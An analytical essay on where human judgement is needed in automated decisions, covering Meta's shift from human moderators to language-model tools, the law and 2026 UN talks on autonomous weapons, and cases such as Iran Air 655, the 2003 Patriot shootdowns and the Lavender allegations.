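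The specialists who settled the case had context beyond the words themselves. The politician compared the hangings to a myth about ancient Egyptians sacrificing people to control the Nile's floods, and he named no target. The news outlet's caption described the strong reaction in parliament without endorsing the speech. Meta allowed posts that repeated a threat in order to raise awareness, but at the time this exception appeared only in its internal guidance. A moderator who missed these details could easily mistake the speech for a call to kill.

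People who know a country well can still disagree about how much risk to accept from an angry speech. In *Digital Rights Foundation Public Comment on Oversight Board Case 2023-038-FB-MR*, written for a Pakistani digital rights group, Khan (2024) argued that Meta should have removed the video.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove they are right, either. In another case, two reviewers read a news report about the Taliban as praise, and Facebook removed it. The Oversight Board thought their mistake understandable because Meta defined "praise" so broadly. Meta had a system for rechecking doubtful removals, but this one wasn't rechecked because the software had ranked other posts higher and Meta had assigned too few reviewers to that market. Sending uncertain cases to people works only if there are enough reviewers to check them all.

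Where restoring a harmful post would be especially dangerous, a platform can require two moderators to agree before it reverses a removal. Suppose restoring a real threat does ten times as much harm as removing a harmless post. If one moderator reviews each of the 100,000 uncertain cases, the platform corrects 17,500 mistaken removals but restores 2,250 threats, which do as much harm as 22,500 mistaken removals. If a second moderator must confirm each reversal, and the two make mistakes independently, the platform corrects 12,250 mistaken removals and restores only about 68 threats, which do as much harm as 680 mistaken removals. The second moderator reviews only the 19,750 cases that the first would reverse.

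The same vague rule led both moderators in the Taliban case to err, so their mistakes were not independent. A second opinion is worth less when both reviewers rely on the same bad instructions, and a clearer rule would probably help more.

### Replacing moderators with AI

Large platforms have since cut moderation staff deliberately. TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026, a fall of 41 per cent. It had, however, added 64 since the previous report.

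In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on contractors such as Accenture and more on tools built from large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). It promised to deploy the new systems only once they consistently outperformed its current methods. According to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), AI had replaced about half of the human moderation on Facebook and Instagram by June, and Meta aimed to exceed 90 per cent by the end of the year. The OECD page is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so its figures should be treated with caution.

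The measured results so far come from Meta itself. In one test, new language models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than Meta's existing software and reviewers did, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). In other early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams and reduced error rates by more than 60 per cent, according to Meta figures quoted in TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*. These results are encouraging, but they cover narrow tasks and don't show how well the models would judge satire or a speech in Pakistan's parliament.

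Meta has also begun to estimate what share of its removals are correct. In the third quarter of 2025 the figure was more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Outsiders can use this figure as a baseline for judging the new systems, but a platform can improve it by removing fewer doubtful posts. Social Media Today makes this objection and notes that Meta's own detection of bullying had fallen by 20 per cent. The Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a finding by Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organisation, that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 per cent during 2025.

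A fair comparison would also count the harmful posts that Meta leaves up. Meta estimates how often users see such posts by labelling samples, but it has started to use AI for the labelling too. If similar models moderate posts and label the samples, both may miss the same harmful posts. Human labels can also shift. Meta's estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.09–0.11 per cent in late 2025, which the company attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

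Automation also means that one fault can affect more decisions at once than a careless moderator could. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta wrongly removed. A platform that dismisses most of its reviewers still needs enough people to notice such a fault and take over while engineers fix it.

If one removal in ten is wrong, as Meta estimated in 2025, the hypothetical moderators would correctly reverse 70,000 of every million removals and wrongly reverse 27,000, a clear gain. If the new systems reduced wrong removals by 60 per cent across the board, the error rate would fall to 4 per cent, and checking every removal would again do slightly more harm than good. Reviewing uncertain cases could still help if the remaining mistakes were concentrated there and people spotted them better than the AI did.

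Meta plans to use AI for repetitive work such as reviewing graphic content, and people for account appeals and reports to the police, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. This division is reasonable because it spares moderators some of the worst material and keeps a person available to users who may lose their accounts. But it doesn't help the owner of a small news page whose report the AI confidently mistakes for propaganda, unless the owner appeals and a person reads the appeal.

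## What weapons law requires of human judgement

The Digital Services Act specifies the stage at which platforms need qualified staff, but no treaty expressly requires a human to approve each attack in war. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, notes that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, does not explicitly call for any particular type or degree of human intervention. Lawyers have to work out what people must do from rules that governments wrote when only people could choose targets.

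### The existing rules on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. They must also spare fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.
- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the attackers should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
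- **Precautions in attack.** People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.
- **Legal review.** Before a state adopts a new weapon, Article 36 requires it to determine whether using the weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances.

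The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the Protocol. Lawyers generally regard distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds those countries too, but disagree about whether legal review is also customary law.

Proportionality is especially difficult to automate because the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. A program might estimate that a strike on a radar would kill three civilians, but somebody has to decide whether destroying the radar justifies those deaths. A commander can largely avoid the question by using an automated weapon only where there are no civilians.

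Lawyers review a weapon long before it is used in an attack. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that to review an AI weapon properly, they must examine how its developers designed it. Unrepresentative training data could make the weapon misidentify targets, and a confusing display could lead its operator to make the wrong decision. However, each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough a review was.

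### How lawyers derive a duty to involve people

International humanitarian law places its duties on people. Those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions, and those who carry it out must take constant care to spare civilians. McFarland argues that they remain bound by these duties when they use an autonomous weapon, so they must keep the practical ability to fulfil them. This requires enough information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, and enough power to change what the weapon does when circumstances change.

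It is harder to say how much supervision is enough. Armies already use weapons that nobody controls after release, including missiles that no one can steer in flight and mines left unattended for long periods. McFarland therefore treats the duty as one of managing risk. The responsible person has to watch for anything that makes an unlawful attack unacceptably likely, and be able to respond. On this approach, a weapon that hunts submarines in the open ocean might need little supervision, while one that operates in a town might need a great deal.

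How much human judgement the law requires also depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that may destroy up to ten military vehicles along a road over six hours. If the mission is one attack, the commander can assess its lawfulness once, before launch. If each strike is a separate attack, somebody may have to make ten assessments, the last using information almost six hours newer than the commander had at launch. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits either reading. But it forbids attackers to bombard clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one, so a commander could not treat a whole city as a single target just because one weapon covers it.

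The duty to call off an attack raises a similar problem, because nobody will learn that the target is civilian if nobody is watching. Still, states have not accepted a ban on every missile that its operator cannot recall, which would follow if the law always required a human on the loop. The duty to take precautions when choosing a weapon supports a narrower claim. If a commander has two suitable weapons and could stop only one of them after launch, using the other near civilians would be hard to justify.

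Just Security proposes looking for human judgement in the combined work of developers, commanders and operators. Operators can guide a weapon, observe it and end an engagement, but in some ways they have the least control of the three groups. A commander who limits where a weapon is used, for how long and against which types of target may prevent more harm than an operator who has to intervene at the last moment.

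This is a realistic account of how people control weapons, but it could make weak supervision look adequate. Developers and commanders act on forecasts. If a column of refugees enters the road an hour after launch, the commander's planning will not protect them unless the weapon can recognise them or somebody can stop it. The longer a weapon operates and the more civilians may enter its area, the less a decision made before launch can replace supervision.

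### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in its current form in 2023. The directive is an internal order, so the department can change it without the agreement of Congress or other countries.

Its definitions depend mainly on who selects the target. The operator selects the target of a semi-autonomous weapon, while an autonomous weapon can select its own. Autonomous weapons include operator-supervised ones, which a person can stop before they cause unacceptable damage.

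The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not say what level is appropriate. American diplomats have told the UN weapons talks that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. They have also said that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. The directive therefore does not always require a human in the loop, or even on the loop.

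A flexible standard can cover both a gun that must fire within seconds and an air strike that takes days to plan. But people outside the Pentagon cannot easily show that a weapon fails to meet it.

To compensate for this vagueness, the directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review for an urgent military need, but not the ordinary legal review.

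Four categories of weapon are exempt from the senior review.

| Exempt category | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A missile that homes in on a target its operator chose |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, and target only objects | A gun that shoots down rockets fired at a base |
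| Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, and target only objects | A gun on an uncrewed boat that shoots down drones |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | A jammer that disrupts a drone's electronics |

These weapons must still meet the standard of appropriate human judgement. The case for an exemption is strongest for base defence, where people can die while a weapon waits for human approval and the intended targets are rockets or drones. The case is weaker for defending uncrewed vessels. The operator has just as little time, but a wrong shot could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft to protect a vessel with no one aboard.

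### The 2026 targeting doctrine and presidential memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained it, according to a report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop, because a person initiates each action. It also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is close to a human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

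This forecast appears in a new chapter on the future of targeting and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. But it does not provide the unambiguous ethical guidelines that it says AI-enhanced decisions require.

Asked about the changes, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive does not guarantee it. Anthropic, whose AI tools the Pentagon uses on classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that humans should make the final decision to use force.

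A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended by late September, so anyone relying on the 2023 definitions and exemptions should check whether a newer version has replaced them. The most important changes would be a lower standard of human judgement, fewer senior reviews or wider exemptions.

British policy is similarly flexible. Since 2022 the Ministry of Defence has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide that involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. In September 2026 British diplomats said at the UN talks that they wanted further work with broad support, but announced no change in national policy.

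### What the UN expert group agreed

Governments have discussed common rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

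The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The UN disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The session had actually run into the early hours of 5 September, but the chair had proposed stopping the official clock.

The group's draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements, and make sure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time or that it could neutralise itself. For the weapon on the road, the limits would be military vehicles, six hours, that stretch of road and ten strikes. The draft set no maximum for any of these, so a commander could still have set the duration at six days.

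Delegations met the following week and discussed what the final report had kept and left out, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table compares the December draft with the outcome that they and other participants described.

| December 2025 draft | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human judgement and control are needed to comply with the law | Kept, with changes to the wording |
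| Responsibility cannot pass to a machine | Kept |
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as IHL requires | Removed |
| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with narrow exceptions | Removed |
| No significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon without human intervention | Removed |
| Legal review of significant modifications | Removed |
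| Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Use only against military objects | Removed before the September session |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Not named among the losses |
| A means of deactivation or self-destruction | Not named among the losses |

The silence about the limits and the means of deactivation is weak evidence that they survived in some form. Norway said the report laid out some basic measures for keeping humans in control. However, Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human judgement, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the report mostly restated general rules and gave developers and users no specific guidance.

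*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a United Nations transcript of the session on 3 September, records why the chair deleted a paragraph saying that states "shall" refrain from making or transferring unlawful weapons. Some governments would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. The chair left the matter for possible negotiations.

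The December draft asked states to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The chair also changed this text, saying that understanding was difficult to ensure. The new wording requires only that people *can* understand the capabilities and limitations. A state could meet it by providing a clear manual and a good training course, even if the officer who launched the weapon had not read the manual or taken the course.

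The group also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. All four had appeared in the July 2026 draft, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Brazil said that every earlier version had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December draft does not use those words. These four properties matter because a person cannot judge whether an attack will be lawful without some idea of how the weapon will behave, and investigators cannot assign responsibility afterwards without a record of what it did.

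Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for insisting on changes that weakened the text. It also objects that the report now refers only to IHL instead of international law in general. The chair and Brazil described the scope as international law applicable in armed conflict, which may be somewhat wider than IHL. The difference affects arguments like Shany and Shereshevsky's, which rely on human rights law to protect the dignity of people under attack.

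Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name those delegations. The United States said instead that the group needed more time to agree on how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. None of these public statements links each deletion to the government that asked for it.

### The chair's reading and Turkey's reservation

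According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before the group adopted the report that its description of an autonomous weapon refers to what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. By that reading, a gun with an automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon even when an operator approves every shot.

The description also refers to a "specific group of targets". The chair said this means a group the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon chooses among them, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The drone swarm in the earlier example, sent after a formation of tanks, would probably fall outside the description if it could attack only those tanks, but it would fall within the description if it could attack any tank it found.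 The chair's distinction does not settle how to classify the swarm once the formation scatters and other tanks arrive.

Ireland and Colombia later said the chair's reading should inform future work. Applying that reading would make it harder for a manufacturer to avoid new rules by describing an autonomous weapon's main purpose as something else.

Turkey joined the consensus but set out a much narrower view of what the text meant:

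- The report creates no new legal obligations, and where it says "must" it only restates duties that each state already has. Turkey stressed that it has not joined Additional Protocol I.
- The references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL, and do not require constant direct control during every phase of a weapon's use.
- The group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, or the basis for one.

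Turkey's point about constant control is compatible with most of the legal arguments above, since few lawyers claim that IHL requires constant control. Turkey's refusal to treat the text as evidence of customary law matters more, because supporters of regulation might otherwise cite the report in a few years to show that states had already accepted its rules as binding.

Turkey also said that a paragraph on mission parameters would still let a weapon act by itself within limits a human had authorised. The following week, Norway and France listed a rule on mission parameters among the missing elements. The group had probably dropped it in the final hours, after Turkey spoke.

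### The case for binding rules

The ICRC accepts that armies may use some autonomous weapons, but wants a treaty to ban those that target people and those whose effects are unpredictable. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Such a weapon would have to recognise civilians as well as fighters who were wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also expects that these weapons would spread to police forces and criminals. Police may normally use force only when absolutely necessary, a judgement that seems even harder to automate than the choice of a military target.

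For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A tank remains a military objective, but a civilian bus is one only while it is carrying soldiers, and commuters may have replaced them by the time a weapon strikes.

This proposal to let machines target objects but not people is practical because it removes many of the hardest judgements from the machine. Attackers would still have to assess proportionality when, for example, a tank is parked beside a school. Machines could also still kill the crews of military vehicles, so the proposal reduces the risk of mistakes more than it answers the objection that machines should not decide to kill.

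Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, supports a similar ban and would also prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that without such control nobody can be properly accountable for a weapon, and that users need to understand in practical terms how the weapon works. From the coalition's point of view, then, the change from "understood" to "can be understood" is a real loss.

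Governments that want a treaty also stress the benefits of common rules. Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. At present, one country could conclude that IHL requires a human on the loop when an autonomous weapon is used in a town, while its ally concludes that limits set before launch are enough. Each could defend its view. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would give everyone the same obligations. It favours banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

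### The case against binding rules

Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It sees no convincing reason for additional restrictions, and says that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. At the September meeting, American diplomats proposed more work on how the current rules apply, and voluntary exchanges about how states follow them. Israel insisted that the experts' report did not prejudge what kind of instrument might follow.

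These governments are right that IHL already applies to autonomous weapons, and supporters of a treaty agree. The two sides disagree about whether the law is specific enough. The uncertainty over what counts as one attack suggests that it is not, at least for weapons that operate for hours and choose among many targets.

Specific rules do have drawbacks. A two-hour limit might make sense near a town but be useless for a weapon that guards a ship at sea. India warned against impeding legitimate research and asked others to recognise that states face different security threats. But the December draft allowed for these differences by asking states to set limits and leaving the numbers to them, so it is hard to argue that such a rule would be too rigid. A state might more reasonably fear that its enemies would ignore the rule, since outsiders cannot easily inspect a weapon's software or see which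 limits its commander chose.

Singapore would like binding rules eventually, but considers a treaty premature and doubts that one would be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) suggests following the example of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which supporters negotiated outside the CCW. Those bans show that willing states can agree on strict rules without the major powers, but that the major powers may not follow. Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty.

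Leaving the CCW would therefore mean giving up a weak agreement that includes the main producers for a stronger one that they probably would not join. South Africa wants to negotiate a treaty but advised against moving the talks elsewhere, because separate processes could deepen the divisions between states.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown by the time the CCW's parties met in Geneva in November. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, 70 of them parties to the convention, or 55 per cent of its members. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a majority was not enough. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC statement quoted by Anews. Some of those states may have wanted a non-binding instrument.

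At the conference, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News' *'Killer robots'*. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

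On 21 November, the parties reached a compromise that gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The mandate used "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Both sides can claim a gain from the change of verb. Supporters of a treaty obtained a mandate to produce an instrument, not just to draft elements of one, as in 2023. Opponents avoided any commitment to make the instrument binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots said that the delay would put civilians at risk.

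The decision imposes no new restrictions. If the group recommends a protocol in 2028, the parties will again need consensus to adopt it, and it will bind only the states that join.

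## Where to place human judgement in the use of a weapon

The UN talks' phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" leaves each state to decide when during an attack a person should exercise that judgement. Much of the public debate is about the moment before a weapon fires. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, objects that the usual idea of a fully autonomous weapon ignores how armed forces plan operations and make decisions. People make choices long before the weapon fires and can make more afterwards, but what they know and what they can still change differ at each step.

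### One attack from planning to aftermath

In the earlier example, a commander wants to destroy up to ten military vehicles on a road within six hours. Suppose the commander has ten loitering munitions, which are drones that carry a warhead, circle over an area until they find a target, and then dive into it.

**Choosing the objective.** The commander wants to keep enemy armour from reaching a bridge. Staff may have days to study the road, consult lawyers and request more intelligence. They can also propose a different method, such as blocking the road, or advise against attacking. They have more freedom at this stage than anyone will have later, but they don't yet know who will be on the road when the munitions arrive.

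The commander exercises judgement by limiting the types of target, the stretch of road and the hours in which the munitions may attack. Suppose 20 civilian vehicles an hour use the road by day, and the munitions mistake one civilian vehicle in 200 for a military one. Over six hours they will encounter 120 civilian vehicles and wrongly attack an average of 0.6. If the commander allows only one hour at night, when two civilian vehicles pass, the average falls to 0.01. An operator who vetoed 70 per cent of the wrongful attacks in the six-hour mission would reduce the average only to 0.18. The disadvantage of the tighter limit is that the enemy may not use the road during that hour. Its benefit also depends on the traffic estimate, which would be far too low if a column of refugees used the road.

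**Activating the weapon.** Just before launch, someone can compare the plan with the latest images of the road and postpone the attack if the traffic has changed. This check is very useful for a missile that lands two minutes later, but for a munition that may strike in the sixth hour after launch, it is useful only if conditions on the road change slowly.

**Approving or vetoing an engagement.** When a munition finds a vehicle, it can send video to an operator, who may notice something the planners could not see in advance, such as that the vehicle is an ambulance. But the camera may not show who is inside or what is behind a nearby wall, and the operator can usually only accept or refuse the target.

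Suppose a munition takes 30 seconds to dive and, to abort the strike, must turn away at least 5 seconds before impact. The video arrives 2 seconds late, the operator needs 10 seconds to recognise a school bus, and the command takes 3 seconds to send and carry out. That leaves 10 seconds to spare, so an operator who is watching another munition for the first 11 seconds will be too late.

Operators may also hesitate to intervene. Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp argue in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* that militaries will adopt autonomous weapons because the weapons process information faster and more accurately than people, and that operators will doubt themselves for the same reason. Jensen and Sharp want states to encourage people to intervene when necessary. Their example is a Soviet officer whose computer warned of an incoming missile strike and rated the warning as highly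 reliable. He declined to report a strike, and the warning was false.

Jensen and Sharp would also hold people responsible for unjustified interventions that make matters worse. This could defeat their purpose, because if the military investigates operators who stop an attack but not those who let a bad one continue, operators are safest doing nothing.

**Assessing the harm.** After a strike, people can examine the wreckage and compare it with the recordings. They can't undo the strike, but they can recall munitions still in the air. If the first of ten munitions hits a bus, assessing the harm within minutes, rather than at the end of the mission, could prevent nine more mistakes.

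### A time budget for missile defence

In missile defence, the enemy decides when the attack begins, and the steps between detection and firing may take only seconds. A missile detected 20 km away arrives in about 67 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, and in about 22 seconds at 900 metres per second. The operator has even less time, because the defenders need some of it to track and intercept the missile.

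Suppose the system needs 8 seconds to track and classify the missile. The interceptor flies at 500 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 2 km from the base, so its flight takes 4 seconds.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the missile is 2 km away | 60 s | 20 s |
| Tracking and classification | −8 s | −8 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −4 s | −4 s |
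| **Left for a human decision** | **48 s** | **8 s** |
| Left if the base reserves 10 s for a second shot | 38 s | None |

In general, the time left for a person is

*H* = (*R* − *m*)/*v* − *m*/*u* − *p*

where *R* is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, *m* the distance at which the interceptor must hit it, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's speed and *p* the time for tracking and classification. Doubling *R* to 40 km would raise the time for a decision about the fast missile from 8 to 30 seconds. A radar placed further out may therefore do more for human judgement than a rule that requires an operator's approval.

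Suppose twelve missiles arrive together. One operator would have an average of 4 seconds for each slow missile and two-thirds of a second for each fast one. If a proper decision takes 10 seconds, one operator can judge four of the slow missiles, and three operators can judge all twelve. No number of operators is enough for the fast missiles, because only 8 seconds are available.

The operator could approve all twelve shots at once. That would be a judgement about the raid as a whole, and if one of the twelve objects on the screen were a friendly aircraft, the approval would cover it too.

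When an operator can't approve each shot, people have to make the important judgements beforehand. They decide when the system may fire by itself, which sector it covers, what speed and flight path mark an object as a missile, and how to keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of the area. During the attack, an operator may still be able to switch the whole system off.

### Iran Air 655: a misreading of correct data

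More time does not guarantee a better decision. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Just over seven minutes passed between when the ship first detected the aircraft and when the decision was made to fire. The captain knew of the possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds of that time, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

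The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. An operator picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but his equipment was still set to receive replies from the area around the airport, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The signal appeared only briefly, but some of the crew were now convinced they were watching a fighter.

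Shortly before the captain decided to fire, a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The ship's system showed it climbing through 12,000 feet. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he trusted his colleagues. The captain's large displays could not show altitude in real time. Investigators suggested that the crew member had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

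The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner's altitude, speed and transponder code, but it was not designed to identify types of aircraft. The crew had to work out what the aircraft was, so they did not simply reject a correct identification. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information Aegis recorded.

Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings. If Crowe was right, a correct reading might not have saved the passengers. Both men were judging their own service members, and Crowe placed the main responsibility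 on Iran, so their views on blame deserve some caution. The recorded data are more reliable, since they contradict the crew's account.

Checking the altitude again would have taken only seconds, but other improvements had to be made before the encounter. The investigators found that US ships in the Gulf lacked current airline schedules and had too few radios to monitor the international air distress frequency and talk to civilian air traffic control at the same time. Crowe wanted the large displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

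The first assessment of the harm was also wrong. Twenty-five minutes after firing, the *Vincennes* reported that it had shot down an F-14. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe then told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor, but the investigation found that it had been climbing within the corridor. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The investigators concluded that one of them, a supervisor, was remembering the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea. Without the ship's data tapes, investigators might have accepted those memories.

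### The Patriot shootdowns: a wrong classification accepted

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people acted on errors made by the Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

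According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the British aircraft, a Tornado, was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado carried a transponder that should have identified it as friendly. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the transponder's failure contributed to the accident. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the transponder had seemed to the crew to be working normally.

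US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Those procedures were part of the problem. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the battery's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile as very broad, covering missiles from around the world. A crew that saw the symbol for an incoming missile and received no friendly reply had little reason to question the classification. The people who chose the criteria had more time than the crew to consider how an aircraft might meet them.

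FlightGlobal also reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which it linked to the battery's communications equipment. The phrase therefore seems to mean that the battery was working apart from the wider network, and doesn't show that the machine fired by itself.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that Patriots in Iraq had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The board also criticised poor identification systems and the military's inability to combine data from the Patriot radar and other sensors. These faults limit what a greater role for operators could achieve, because a crew with more authority but the same misleading information on screen may well make the same decision. The board still called the Patriot a "substantial success", as Fox News reported, and Patriots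 appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

Telling crews to trust the machine might have saved Flight 655 but not the Tornado, and telling them to distrust it would have had the opposite problem. Both crews needed an independent check on what they believed. On the *Vincennes*, the altitude reading could have provided one. The crew in Kuwait needed information from someone who knew where friendly aircraft were flying.

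### Software that proposes targets

Planned strikes usually allow more time than missile defence, but an armed force can use up that time by attacking more targets. The best-known allegations concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used during the war in Gaza. In April 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that Lavender rated how likely people were to belong to armed groups, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

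One officer claimed to have spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The magazine also reported that an internal check found about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications to be wrong.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently to make sure it meets the legal requirements.

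Outsiders cannot fully verify either account. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a military can require an independent examination that some officers, under pressure to produce targets, skip. If the reported figures are correct, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, though people who were marked were not necessarily attacked. One person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours at 20 seconds a name. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who shares a militant's name or now has his old phone.

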